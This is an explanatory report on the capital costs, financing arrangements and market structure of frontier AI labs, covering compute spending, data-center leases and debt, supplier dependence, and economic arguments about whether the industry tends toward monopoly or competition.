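# Capital Costs, Concentration and Financial Fragility in Frontier AI

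## What it costs to compete at the frontier, and who depends on whom

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best level available. At the end of 2025, the five labs with the most computing power were probably OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and goes by SpaceXAI. Their business is expensive because training and running models takes a lot of compute, or processing capacity, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI*, a running set of estimates from the industry research group Epoch AI.

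Costs that high raise two concerns. First, only a few companies may be able to keep paying them, which would leave the best models with a few sellers, or just one. Second, many other companies now depend financially on the labs, including cloud providers that rent them chips, developers that build data centers, lenders that fund the construction, and software firms whose products run on a lab's model. Some of these companies could fail if the labs do worse than expected.

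### Four different costs

"The cost of a frontier model" can mean the cost of the final training run, all of a lab's research compute, running the finished model for customers, or building a data center. These costs range from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions.

The final training run is the long computation that produces the model a company releases. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million. These estimates include only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Assuming, as the paper does, that AI chips lose about 28% of their value a year, a chip used for three months adds around 8% of its price to the cost of the run. Buying the GPT-4 hardware outright cost an estimated $800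 million, twenty times as much, so a company without access to the chips may be unable to do a run even if its estimated cost looks affordable.

*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, in which the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. If costs had kept growing at the earlier rate, the multiple would have been about eighteen. Growth may have slowed, but the estimates are too uncertain to rely on that conclusion.

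Labs spend far more on research compute as a whole than on final training runs. Before a final run, a lab tests ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese developers that had just published accounts, they estimated that share at 12% (Z.ai) and 23% (MiniMax). These estimates cover only three companies and each has wide error bars, but in every case final runs accounted for a minority of the spending.

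Research budgets have since multiplied. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of press reports. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on total compute in 2026. It divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If that split still holds, OpenAI will spend around $25 billion on research compute in 2026.

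Inference is running a trained model to answer users' requests. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on it in the first half of 2026, up 135% in a year, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), which draws on the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for the same period was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That leaves about $6.5 billion for research and everything else. (Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is larger than the $8.945 billion total and presumably includes other research costs, such as salaries.) For OpenAI, the even split again suggests about $25 billion for inference in 2026.

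Inference keeps getting cheaper per task, but its total cost keeps rising because usage grows faster than efficiency, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes. The efficiency gains are large. Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

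A lab's inference costs rise and fall with its number of customers, so they shrink when business turns bad. Research spending is harder to cut, because the lab has to pay for research before it knows whether any customers will come, and cutting it risks having a worse model next year.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center (a gigawatt would power about 800,000 American homes) costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run. It puts the full annual cost at about $8.5 billion, after spreading the construction and equipment costs over the assets' working lives and allowing for the cost of capital. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment stays useful for only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it stays useful for seven.

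Analysts also disagree about what the up-front money buys. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other gear at around 80% of a data center's cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* summarizes work by analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, who put mechanical and electrical systems alone at close to a third. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be true of the same building unless Tully and Bernstein count different things as gear.

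The four costs overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The final run is part of research compute, and research and inference share the same chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so they bear the $38 billion cost as rent, spread over years. Anthropic's own capital expenditure (its spending on long-lived assets) was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to Tully's reading of the prospectus, and others put up the rest of the capital.

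### How much of the world's compute the labs use

The labs set off the rush to build, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that they were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That total includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 15–20%, as well as xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta. The rest probably went to things like the recommender systems behind social media feeds, smaller developers, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

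Epoch AI measured computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Its firmest estimate is for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-center power. That converts to about 1.7 million H100s given the chips OpenAI was likely to be running, and a separate calculation from its reported $16 billion cloud bill gave a similar answer. The evidence on Anthropic is thinner. It consists of about 500,000 H100-equivalents at an Amazon campus in Indiana and an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess what share of each company's chips goes to its AI lab, and settled on roughly half.

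The fraction also depends on the number of chips running worldwide. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but cloud providers need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running by then, and if it takes two, about 12 million were.

This delay affects the headline claim. Epoch AI's September central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. Counting the capacity that clouds use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own services might add up to five percentage points. So "under half" is more likely to be right, but not by a wide margin.

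OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute is probably higher now. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, by Epoch AI's figures, while the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold. In May, Epoch AI gave a simple example in which the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI used the example to show how soon the labs would be unable to keep growing faster than the total, and doubted that the industry could sustain such growth without an economic transformation.

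### Following a dollar

Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Microsoft buys Anthropic's models for its own use or for its products. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure. Much of that goes to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft itself. Anthropic is also arranging capacity through smaller companies, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces where that money ends up.

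Anthropic uses some of the money it receives from Microsoft to lease data-center space from Fluidstack, a neocloud, or newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. Fluidstack leases from the owners of the sites. At one site, Lake Mariner, the owners are project companies belonging to the developer TeraWulf, which borrowed from institutional investors at 7.75% to build. The money therefore passes through Fluidstack to TeraWulf's project companies, and what remains goes to the lenders as interest and repayment.

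The chips are financed separately. AI XPV Platform borrows from investors led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs, buys racks of Google's TPU chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. Anthropic owes rent to the vehicle, and the vehicle owes the lenders, who can claim the racks if the rent stops. Anthropic can use the chips without having to fund their purchase, and the lenders know exactly which payments and equipment back their loan. They release the loan in about sixteen stages, as racks arrive, so that the debt never runs far ahead of the hardware that secures it.

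A customer may also buy Claude through a cloud company's own service, and the cloud company then collects the customer's dollar first. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the two largest independent labs have accounted for such sales differently. Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue, then pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a cut. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 cents of each dollar and did not pay for the compute. Anyone comparing the two companies' revenues or compute bills has to correct for this difference.

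### The promises behind the payments

A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for an agreed amount of capacity even if it uses less. A lab that commits to spend $10 billion with a cloud provider and uses only $6 billion worth of capacity still owes the other $4 billion. Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", Zinner reports, and Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic's arrangements with SpaceXAI are looser, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

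Labs agree to multi-year minimum payments mostly because short-term compute is more expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's statement that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute under multi-year ones. But the longer commitments make it harder for a lab to cut spending if demand falls. Inference costs should shrink when customers leave, yet a lab that has promised years of minimum payments owes the money regardless, and Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut back or leave at short notice.

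Fluidstack signs a lease for a building at Lake Mariner before it is finished, and starts paying rent when TeraWulf hands it over. Until then, the building earns nothing, and the lenders funding its construction rely on TeraWulf's commitment to finish it. Google has agreed to back Fluidstack's rent, but its support takes effect only when the lease begins. Leases that have been signed but have not begun are also easy to overlook. Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a liability on its balance sheet only once it begins, so a company can have promised many years of rent that appears only in the notes to its accounts.

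A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset is later worth less than an agreed amount. Suppose a financing vehicle buys $100 million of chips, and the company leasing them guarantees that they will still be worth $50 million after four years. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, the chips would fetch about $28 million, and the company would owe about $22 million. The guarantee shifts the risk of chips going out of date quickly from the lender to the company.

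Broadcom, which ships Google's TPU chips, has given lenders to AI XPV Platform something close to this. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and if the sale doesn't cover what the protected lenders are owed, Broadcom pays the shortfall up to a limit. The trigger is different, however, because Broadcom owes nothing as long as Anthropic keeps paying, even if the racks lose most of their value. According to Epoch AI, most of the protected lenders accepted 5.75% interest, while those without protection wanted 8.5%. That gap overstates what Broadcom's promise is worth, because part of it reflects the fact that the unprotected lenders are also repaid last.

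### Two kinds of dependence

TeraWulf and Apollo's funds depend on a lab's payments. They have spent or lent money against years of future rent, and although a contract entitles them to that rent, the lab may not have the cash to pay it. A software company that builds its product on Claude or GPT depends on access to a lab's models at a price that leaves it some margin. Even a financially healthy lab can ruin such a company by raising prices, withdrawing the model or launching a competing product. Microsoft depends on Anthropic in both ways, because it sells Anthropic compute and buys access to its models, but it is large enough to survive trouble with either.

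A price war among the labs helps the software company by making models cheaper, but it hurts the landlord because the rent has to come out of the labs' revenue. If one or two labs win outright, the software company faces a seller with the power to charge more, and what happens to a landlord depends on which lab it had as a tenant. The winner's landlord gets paid, while the loser's has to hope that the winner wants the space. That can happen, as when xAI agreed in 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic.

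The bankruptcy of a data-center owner would, on its own, be weak evidence about whether AI was becoming a monopoly. The lab renting the data center might have lost to a dominant rival, or the market might have been so competitive that no lab earned enough to pay the rent.

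## The view that capital costs will leave a few winners

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same streets costs about as much as the first and each set then carries half the water. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the best AI models tends the same way. (Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.)

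### From fixed costs to natural monopoly

The argument starts with fixed costs, which don't change with how much a lab sells. A lab pays for training compute, data and researchers before it has any customers, and each question it answers after that costs very little. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and one cent per question to run. A lab that answers a trillion questions spends a total of two cents on each, while a lab that answers 100 billion spends eleven. The smaller lab has to charge more for the same product or lose money, unless it grows as large as its rival.

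General-purpose models add economies of scope, meaning that one company can supply several products more cheaply than separate companies can. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so a lab can spread one development cost over many industries. A specialist that trains its own large model for one industry has to recover the whole cost from that industry.

Conversations with customers supply training data, which should improve the model and attract more customers, but Vipra and Korinek considered this effect minor beside the savings from scale. They were more concerned about scarce inputs. The first companies into the market had already secured chips, data and experienced researchers, and a late entrant has to pay more for all of them. A researcher at a leading lab, for example, will usually want a large raise to join one that is behind.

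A single producer would be cheapest, because several labs training large models for the same tasks pay for the same work several times. Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few producers at the frontier, with strong competition among less capable models. They didn't think the costs of 2023 were high enough to keep newcomers out for long, even though Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. They expected the rising cost of larger models to become the barrier.

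Newcomers arrived quickly. In 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market that OpenAI's GPT-4 dominated. By the time they revised the paper as *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. The top two models were so close that users would prefer the leader's answer only about 55% of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

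The revised paper therefore describes fierce competition but still raises the concern about costs. As the investment needed for a frontier model grows, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. The market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether it would grow faster than the required investment. They suggested that rising costs had already contributed to the deals that absorbed three smaller AI companies in 2024. In one, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal with the remaining company.

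In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the comparison with natural monopolies. But the revised argument is harder to dismiss than the original because it requires only that the cost of staying at the frontier rise faster than the revenue available to pay for it.

### Why a growing market may not make room for more firms

A growing market usually makes room for more sellers. If opening a pharmacy costs the same everywhere, a city can support more pharmacies than a village. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, the economist John Sutton (2007) explained why some industries don't follow this pattern. Firms in these industries can make their products more attractive by making upfront investments they can't recover, for example in research or advertising. Sutton calls this an endogenous sunk cost because the firms' rivalry determines its size.

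When such a market doubles in size, the same improvement in quality brings in about twice as much revenue, so a firm can justify spending more to achieve it. Its rivals have the same incentive, and any that don't keep up lose customers. The extra revenue goes into bigger research budgets at the existing firms, which a newcomer has to match before it can sell much.

*Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) compares restaurants and newspapers across US cities. Restaurants improve mainly by spending more on each meal. Larger cities had a wider range of restaurant quality, and each restaurant kept a small share of the market. Newspapers improve by spending more on reporting, which costs the same however many copies they sell. Larger cities had better newspapers, but their newspaper markets didn't fragment.

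AI labs are closer to newspapers than to restaurants, since training a better model costs the same however many people use it. But a lab can also improve an answer by letting the model compute for longer, and that cost rises with every question, as a restaurant's costs rise with every meal.

Heavy research spending doesn't always produce a concentrated industry, either. *Technology and Market Structure* (Sutton, 2001) develops a more general theory, which is summarized in *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008). Many firms can survive if research on one kind of product does little to win customers from the makers of another. A better heart drug takes no sales from antibiotics. Where one line of research improves products across the whole market, the biggest spender can take customers from everyone. Economies of scope therefore matter more to the argument than they first appear to, because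 they put AI labs that serve different customers, such as programmers, lawyers and travel agents, in competition with one another.

Sheldon thought genetically modified crops might fit the theory. Start-ups populated the industry in the 1980s. The cost of competing rose in the 1990s, once a firm needed several kinds of genetic technology together, and large companies bought the start-ups. From 1998, six firms accounted for over 80% of US trials of new modified crops. Sheldon offered this as a plausible reading of the industry's history and did not test it statistically.

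### How many labs can the market pay for?

In a simple model of the argument, N identical labs sell the same product, and each pays a fixed cost F every year. Each lab decides how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. Demand is unit-elastic, meaning that the market's yearly revenue is S whatever the price.

If each unit costs c to produce, Sheldon shows that the price settles at c × N/(N − 1). Three labs charge 1.5 times their running costs, and two labs charge double. The share of revenue left after running costs is 1/N. Each lab takes in S/N and keeps 1/N of that, so it has S/N² to put towards its fixed cost. New labs enter as long as that covers F, which gives the formula that Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take from Sutton:

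N = √(S/F)

Suppose that the labs together earn $360 billion a year and that staying at the frontier costs each of them $40 billion. Then N is √(360/40) = 3, so three labs survive. Each has $120 billion of revenue and $40 billion left after running costs, which just covers the cost of staying at the frontier. With a fourth lab, each would have $22.5 billion left, and all four would lose money.

| Market revenue | Fixed cost per lab | Labs that survive | Left for each lab before fixed cost |
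|---|---|---|---|
| $360 billion | $40 billion | 3 | $40 billion |
| $720 billion | $40 billion | 4 | $45 billion |
| $720 billion | $80 billion | 3 | $80 billion |
| $720 billion | $160 billion | 2 | $180 billion |

These figures are illustrative, though $40 billion isn't far from what the largest labs spend. OpenAI's research compute alone may cost about $25 billion in 2026. In the last row, revenue has doubled but the fixed cost has quadrupled, so the market supports one fewer lab.

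F is given in this model, but firms choose it in Sutton's full model. Suppose quality is measured so that customers will pay twice as much for a product that is twice as good, and the cost of reaching quality u is proportional to u^γ. The equations Sheldon sets out then imply that, as the market grows, the number of firms N approaches the solution of (N − 1)²/N = γ/2. If doubling quality costs four times as much (γ = 2), the limit is about 2.6 firms. If it costs about a thousand times as much (γ = 10), the limit is nearly seven.

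So there is room for more labs if returns to research spending diminish quickly. In Ford and Stern's example with γ = 2, about three firms share the market when the race for quality begins, and that number slowly falls as the market grows. Customers still gain, because quality rises faster than price.

AI strains several of the assumptions behind the formula:

- **Equal firms.** Google and Meta can pay for models out of advertising revenue, so they could stay in a market that doesn't cover their costs.
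- **Unit-elastic demand.** Usage has grown faster than the cost per task has fallen, which may mean that lower prices increase total spending. That would enlarge the market, but demand this sensitive to price also narrows margins, so the effect on the number of labs could go either way.
- **Breaking even every year.** Investors have funded labs through years of losses in the hope of later profits. The market can therefore hold more labs than the formula allows for as long as investors remain willing.
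- **Identical products.** Models differ in what they do well, which weakens price competition and helps more labs survive.

The assumption that labs compete on quantity is more plausible. Labs commit to computing capacity well ahead of demand, and a lab whose chips are already fully used gains little by undercutting its rivals.

If labs with identical products competed on price instead, only one could survive. Two labs would undercut each other until the price covered only their running costs, leaving nothing for the fixed costs, F. Korinek and Vipra thought that pricing in 2024 was close to this kind of competition. On this theory, low prices are one way a market becomes a monopoly, because labs still have to pay their fixed costs.

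### Advantages that build up over time

The formula treats every year separately. People who expect a few winners also think that success in one year makes the next year's costs easier to bear.

Capital costs may leave only a few winners partly because labs that reserved chip capacity early, under multi-year contracts, pay less for it than latecomers. The chip analyst Dylan Patel puts the cost of compute at around $10–15 million per megawatt and says that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A lab can spend the difference on training its next model. Margins were far smaller in 2024, when prices barely covered running costs. But the $50 million figure is a best case, and it applies to compute that serves customers. Once research is included, Anthropic spends about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, which leaves a much thinner margin.

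Borrowing is cheaper for large, established companies. Hyperscalers planned about $700 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, was financing part of its share with a 100-year bond. Few lenders would offer such terms to a company that depends on sales of its models. Each percentage point of interest on a $38 billion data center adds $380 million a year, and an independent lab pays some of that through its rent.

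A lab can get around this by allying with a hyperscaler. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, describe three such coalitions: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with its own Gemini models. They argue that cheap capital lets these coalitions win business customers through low prices and ample capacity. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), makes a similar argument and notes that the smaller labs Mistral and Cohere partnered with Microsoft and Oracle. It concludes that joining a coalition "is becoming necessary for survival", although a few partnerships are weak evidence for that.

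Kshirsagar and Chen themselves doubted that more training capacity would give a lasting advantage. It would do so only if additional compute kept producing much better models, and in January 2026 they thought capabilities were plateauing. Models improved a great deal over the rest of the year, so this reason for doubt now looks weak.

The most important advantage could be AI that speeds up AI research. A lab with a better model than its rivals can use it to develop the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could let the leader keep extending its lead, provided that progress doesn't become harder too quickly. The leader would also need to have better tools than its rivals. If a lab sells its best model as soon as it's ready, competitors can use it for their own research, so Korinek and Vipra suggest ensuring that outsiders get quick access to the leading labs' most capable tools.

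User data is a weaker advantage than it looks. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that customer data can favor firms that are behind if each additional batch helps less than the one before.

### Three or four firms instead of one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that he expected AI to have as many players as cloud computing, "three, maybe four", rather than a monopoly. He said monopolies like Facebook's ordinarily come from network effects, whereas high entry costs tend to leave a small number of firms. He argued that an investor who gave a newcomer $100 billion would also be betting that it could do everything else the incumbents had learned to do, and that its arrival would reduce the profits it hoped to share.

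Amodei expected the survivors to earn reasonable profits. He cited Cournot competition and added that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, which makes AI models less interchangeable than cloud services.

Differentiation lets more labs survive, but it doesn't protect them from fixed costs that grow faster than revenue. In his stylized example, $50 billion of compute for customers brings in $150 billion of revenue, a margin of two-thirds. Three identical firms in the Cournot model keep only one-third. If every lab could keep two-thirds of its revenue regardless of how many rivals it had, the $360 billion market with fixed costs of $40 billion per lab would support six labs instead of three. If revenue then doubled and fixed costs quadrupled, it would support only three.

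Amodei gave two reasons why capital costs might stop limiting the number of labs. He said that returns to training compute diminish, so beyond a certain budget an extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. He also expected training budgets to level off eventually, because they can't keep growing much faster than the economy. Sutton's theory suggests some caution about the second reason. If the market keeps growing after budgets level off, rivals have a reason to raise their budgets along with it, and the number of labs may not recover.

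Amodei raised one counter-argument to his own forecast. If AI models could produce new models by themselves, that ability might spread through the whole economy and leave no company with any protection from competitors. Korinek and Vipra start from a similar possibility, but their scenario ends in a monopoly because they assume that the leader stays ahead in using the ability.

Amodei has an interest in predicting a small group of profitable firms, which would appeal to Anthropic's investors and alarm regulators less than a monopoly. He joked that his lawyers never want him to say the word "monopoly". By at least one count, the market also looks more crowded than his forecast. The OECD calls it highly oligopolistic, but found that the number of developers offering the best available trade-off between price and quality had risen from two to eight in three years. That count can include developers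 of cheap models as well as those of the most capable ones, so it doesn't mean that eight labs were at the frontier in Amodei's sense.

### What happens to the losing labs' suppliers

If only a few labs survive, the others' suppliers will lose customers. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which often competed for years at a heavy loss, each hoping to win the market. When the losses became unsustainable, one or a few platforms survived and began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra don't extend the comparison to suppliers, but it implies that if a lab drops out, whoever built a data center for it will be left with capacity the lab no longer wants.

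In the textbook model, firms that can't recover their fixed costs merge or, when their equipment becomes obsolete, leave the market instead of replacing it. A lab with years of take-or-pay commitments can't leave so easily, and its suppliers may not learn that it can't recover its costs until it misses a payment.

A lab with a good model can also end up in this position. Amodei described the risk of buying compute for demand that arrives late to Dwarkesh Patel: "if you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves". Fortune (2026) reported that this risk is why Anthropic's spending plans are relatively cautious.

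The surviving labs may still use the unwanted capacity. In the earlier example, three labs have combined fixed costs of $120 billion, while the two labs in the larger market have $320 billion. If most of this spending is on compute, total demand for chips rises even though there is one fewer lab. The survivors also need capacity to serve the failed lab's customers, and they may rent its old sites, much as Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1.

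But the supplier may not get the price it was counting on. It has only a few possible tenants, which already have contracts elsewhere and may prefer different chips. Suppose a data-center owner expected $100 million a year in rent and owes its lenders $80 million. If a surviving lab takes the site at 30% less, the rent falls $10 million short of the debt payments every year, even with every chip in use. A long search for a tenant makes this worse, since the chips lose value while they sit idle.

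The danger is greatest for suppliers that have borrowed to build for particular labs. Oracle, for example, has been expanding its data centers for customers including OpenAI and Meta while arranging up to $50 billion of financing tied to contracted demand, according to a newsletter from the venture capital firm Mayfield. A hyperscaler with many cloud customers can more easily find another use for its chips.

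## The view that high costs will not protect anyone

High training costs protect a leading lab only if its competitors have to pay them too. Goldstein and Salib argue that competitors mostly don't, because a company that waits six months can match today's best model for a small fraction of its cost. If they are right, heavy spending at the frontier won't produce a monopoly, and it may not produce profits either.

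### Tests for a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib were answering the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think AI has the structure of a natural monopoly and want governments to act now. Formally, a natural monopoly has subadditive costs. If C(Q) is one firm's cost of producing a total output Q, dividing that output between two firms, as Q₁ and Q₂, costs more:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

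High fixed costs can create a natural monopoly, but only if one firm's investment can supply the whole market. If a single factory could make all the ping-pong balls in the world, a second would be a waste, and price competition would stop both owners from recovering their building costs. But if the first factory is already running at capacity, a rival may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first owner could. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs, but Goldstein and Salib note that they turned out not to be natural monopolies.

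The size of the fixed costs relative to the market is therefore what matters. Goldstein and Salib compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion for inference and the $13 billion or more that OpenAI expected in revenue for 2025. This comparison is the weakest step in their argument, because the $1 billion covers the training of only one model, a small part of what OpenAI spends on research compute. A footnote in the article attributes the labs' losses mainly to investment in research, development and growth, but much of that investment is itself a fixed cost of staying at the frontier.

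A market can also become a monopoly through network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. In AI, these effects would come from user data. Goldstein and Salib think such data now matters little, because labs improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led it to the right ones. Engineers can write such problems without customers. Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, is less sure. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that a lab gets records of customers' corrections and preferences only by serving customers, and that rivals can't easily buy them.

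The market looks competitive today. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within the past few years. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the transformer (the design behind today's language models), but start-ups still overtook it. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* also finds little sign of durable market power. But this evidence can't show whether the market will stay competitive, because companies racing to become a monopolist also compete hard until one succeeds.

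### How followers catch up

**Falling training costs.** Better methods halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost $500 million eight months later and $125 million after two years. Goldstein and Salib compare this with railways. If the cost of laying track had fallen this fast in the 19th century, a second railway could have undercut the first within a few years.

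Followers also benefit from diminishing returns to compute. In an early study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute reduced a model's prediction error by only about 11%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget might therefore have a model that is only somewhat worse. Customers may still care about the difference, however. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplied a model's share of usage by about fifteen on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to most models.

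Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. GPT-4 was less capable and had cost over $100 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure excluded the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes similar costs, and that anyone can now train a model like V3 for about $5 million because the research has already been done. That research helps a company trying to match V3, but not one trying to match a lab that keeps its methods secret.

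A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a leading model many prompts and training its own model to produce similar responses. This saves it much of the cost of obtaining expert data. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusations remain contested.

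Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) modelled how this affects a market in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* A customer gets a value of s × q − p from a model of quality q and price p, where s measures how much the customer cares about quality. Suppose s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the leading model has quality 10 and a price of 5. Without a rival, everyone with s above 0.5 buys it, which is half the market. If a copy with quality 6 appears at a price of 2, only customers with s above 0.75 stay with the leader, so its sales halve. If the copy has quality 8 at the same price, the leader loses every customer, because its model costs 3 more and the extra quality is worth at most 2 to anyone.

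Sen and colleagues find that a large enough penalty can stop distillation completely if the leader can detect it. But the leader can then charge a monopoly price, so customers may be worse off. When detection is unreliable, the leader can instead distill its own model and sell the result cheaply, which keeps prices lower but may take sales from its flagship.

It is unclear how much of the leader's ability a copy acquires. Taboga notes that a model trained on good answers hasn't learned to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong at least once in a 100-step task is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A copy may therefore do well on benchmarks of short questions but badly on tasks that take a day. Labs can also hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy.

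**Open weights.** When a lab publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run the model without having paid to train it. Competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of inference, and that limits what labs can charge for comparable models. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, compare the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. (A token is a chunk of text, about three-quarters of a word.)

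Many customers were still paying the higher price, so the ceiling is the price of the open model plus whatever extra the customer will pay for better answers, faster service or a supplier they can hold to a contract. Serving an open model to millions of people also requires chips, which don't come with the published weights. Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it ran out of capacity.

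The low Chinese prices don't appear to be below the cost of inference. TechNode (2026) reports UBS estimates that Chinese developers charge 10–20% of foreign prices and still keep gross margins of 20–40%. Gross margins exclude research spending, so a developer with these margins could still lose money overall, but it wouldn't lose more with each sale.

**Customers who switch.** Programs send a language model text and get text back, so changing suppliers can be as simple as editing a configuration file. Fradkin found in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. This makes customers easier to win, but Fradkin also took it as a sign that the models are good at different things, which gives their makers some power over prices.

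Between January 2025 and July 2026, the share of OpenRouter traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, according to Taboga. Usage of these models on OpenRouter still grew almost fortyfold because the marketplace grew so quickly. However, OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed for switching between models, and a company that has connected a coding agent to all its internal systems will find it harder to switch providers.

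### Whether frontier research still pays

A lab needs some profit from being ahead, or it has no reason to pay for the research. Goldstein and Salib accept this and argue that a little market power might be good for AI. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. As Goldstein and Salib read that work, firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from the results. With about four labs at the frontier and followers a few months behind, AI might be close to that point. The leaders would earn high profits on abilities nobody else offered, followers would compete those profits away, and the leaders would have to innovate again. For now, Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry's prices and structure alone even if it turned out to be a natural monopoly.

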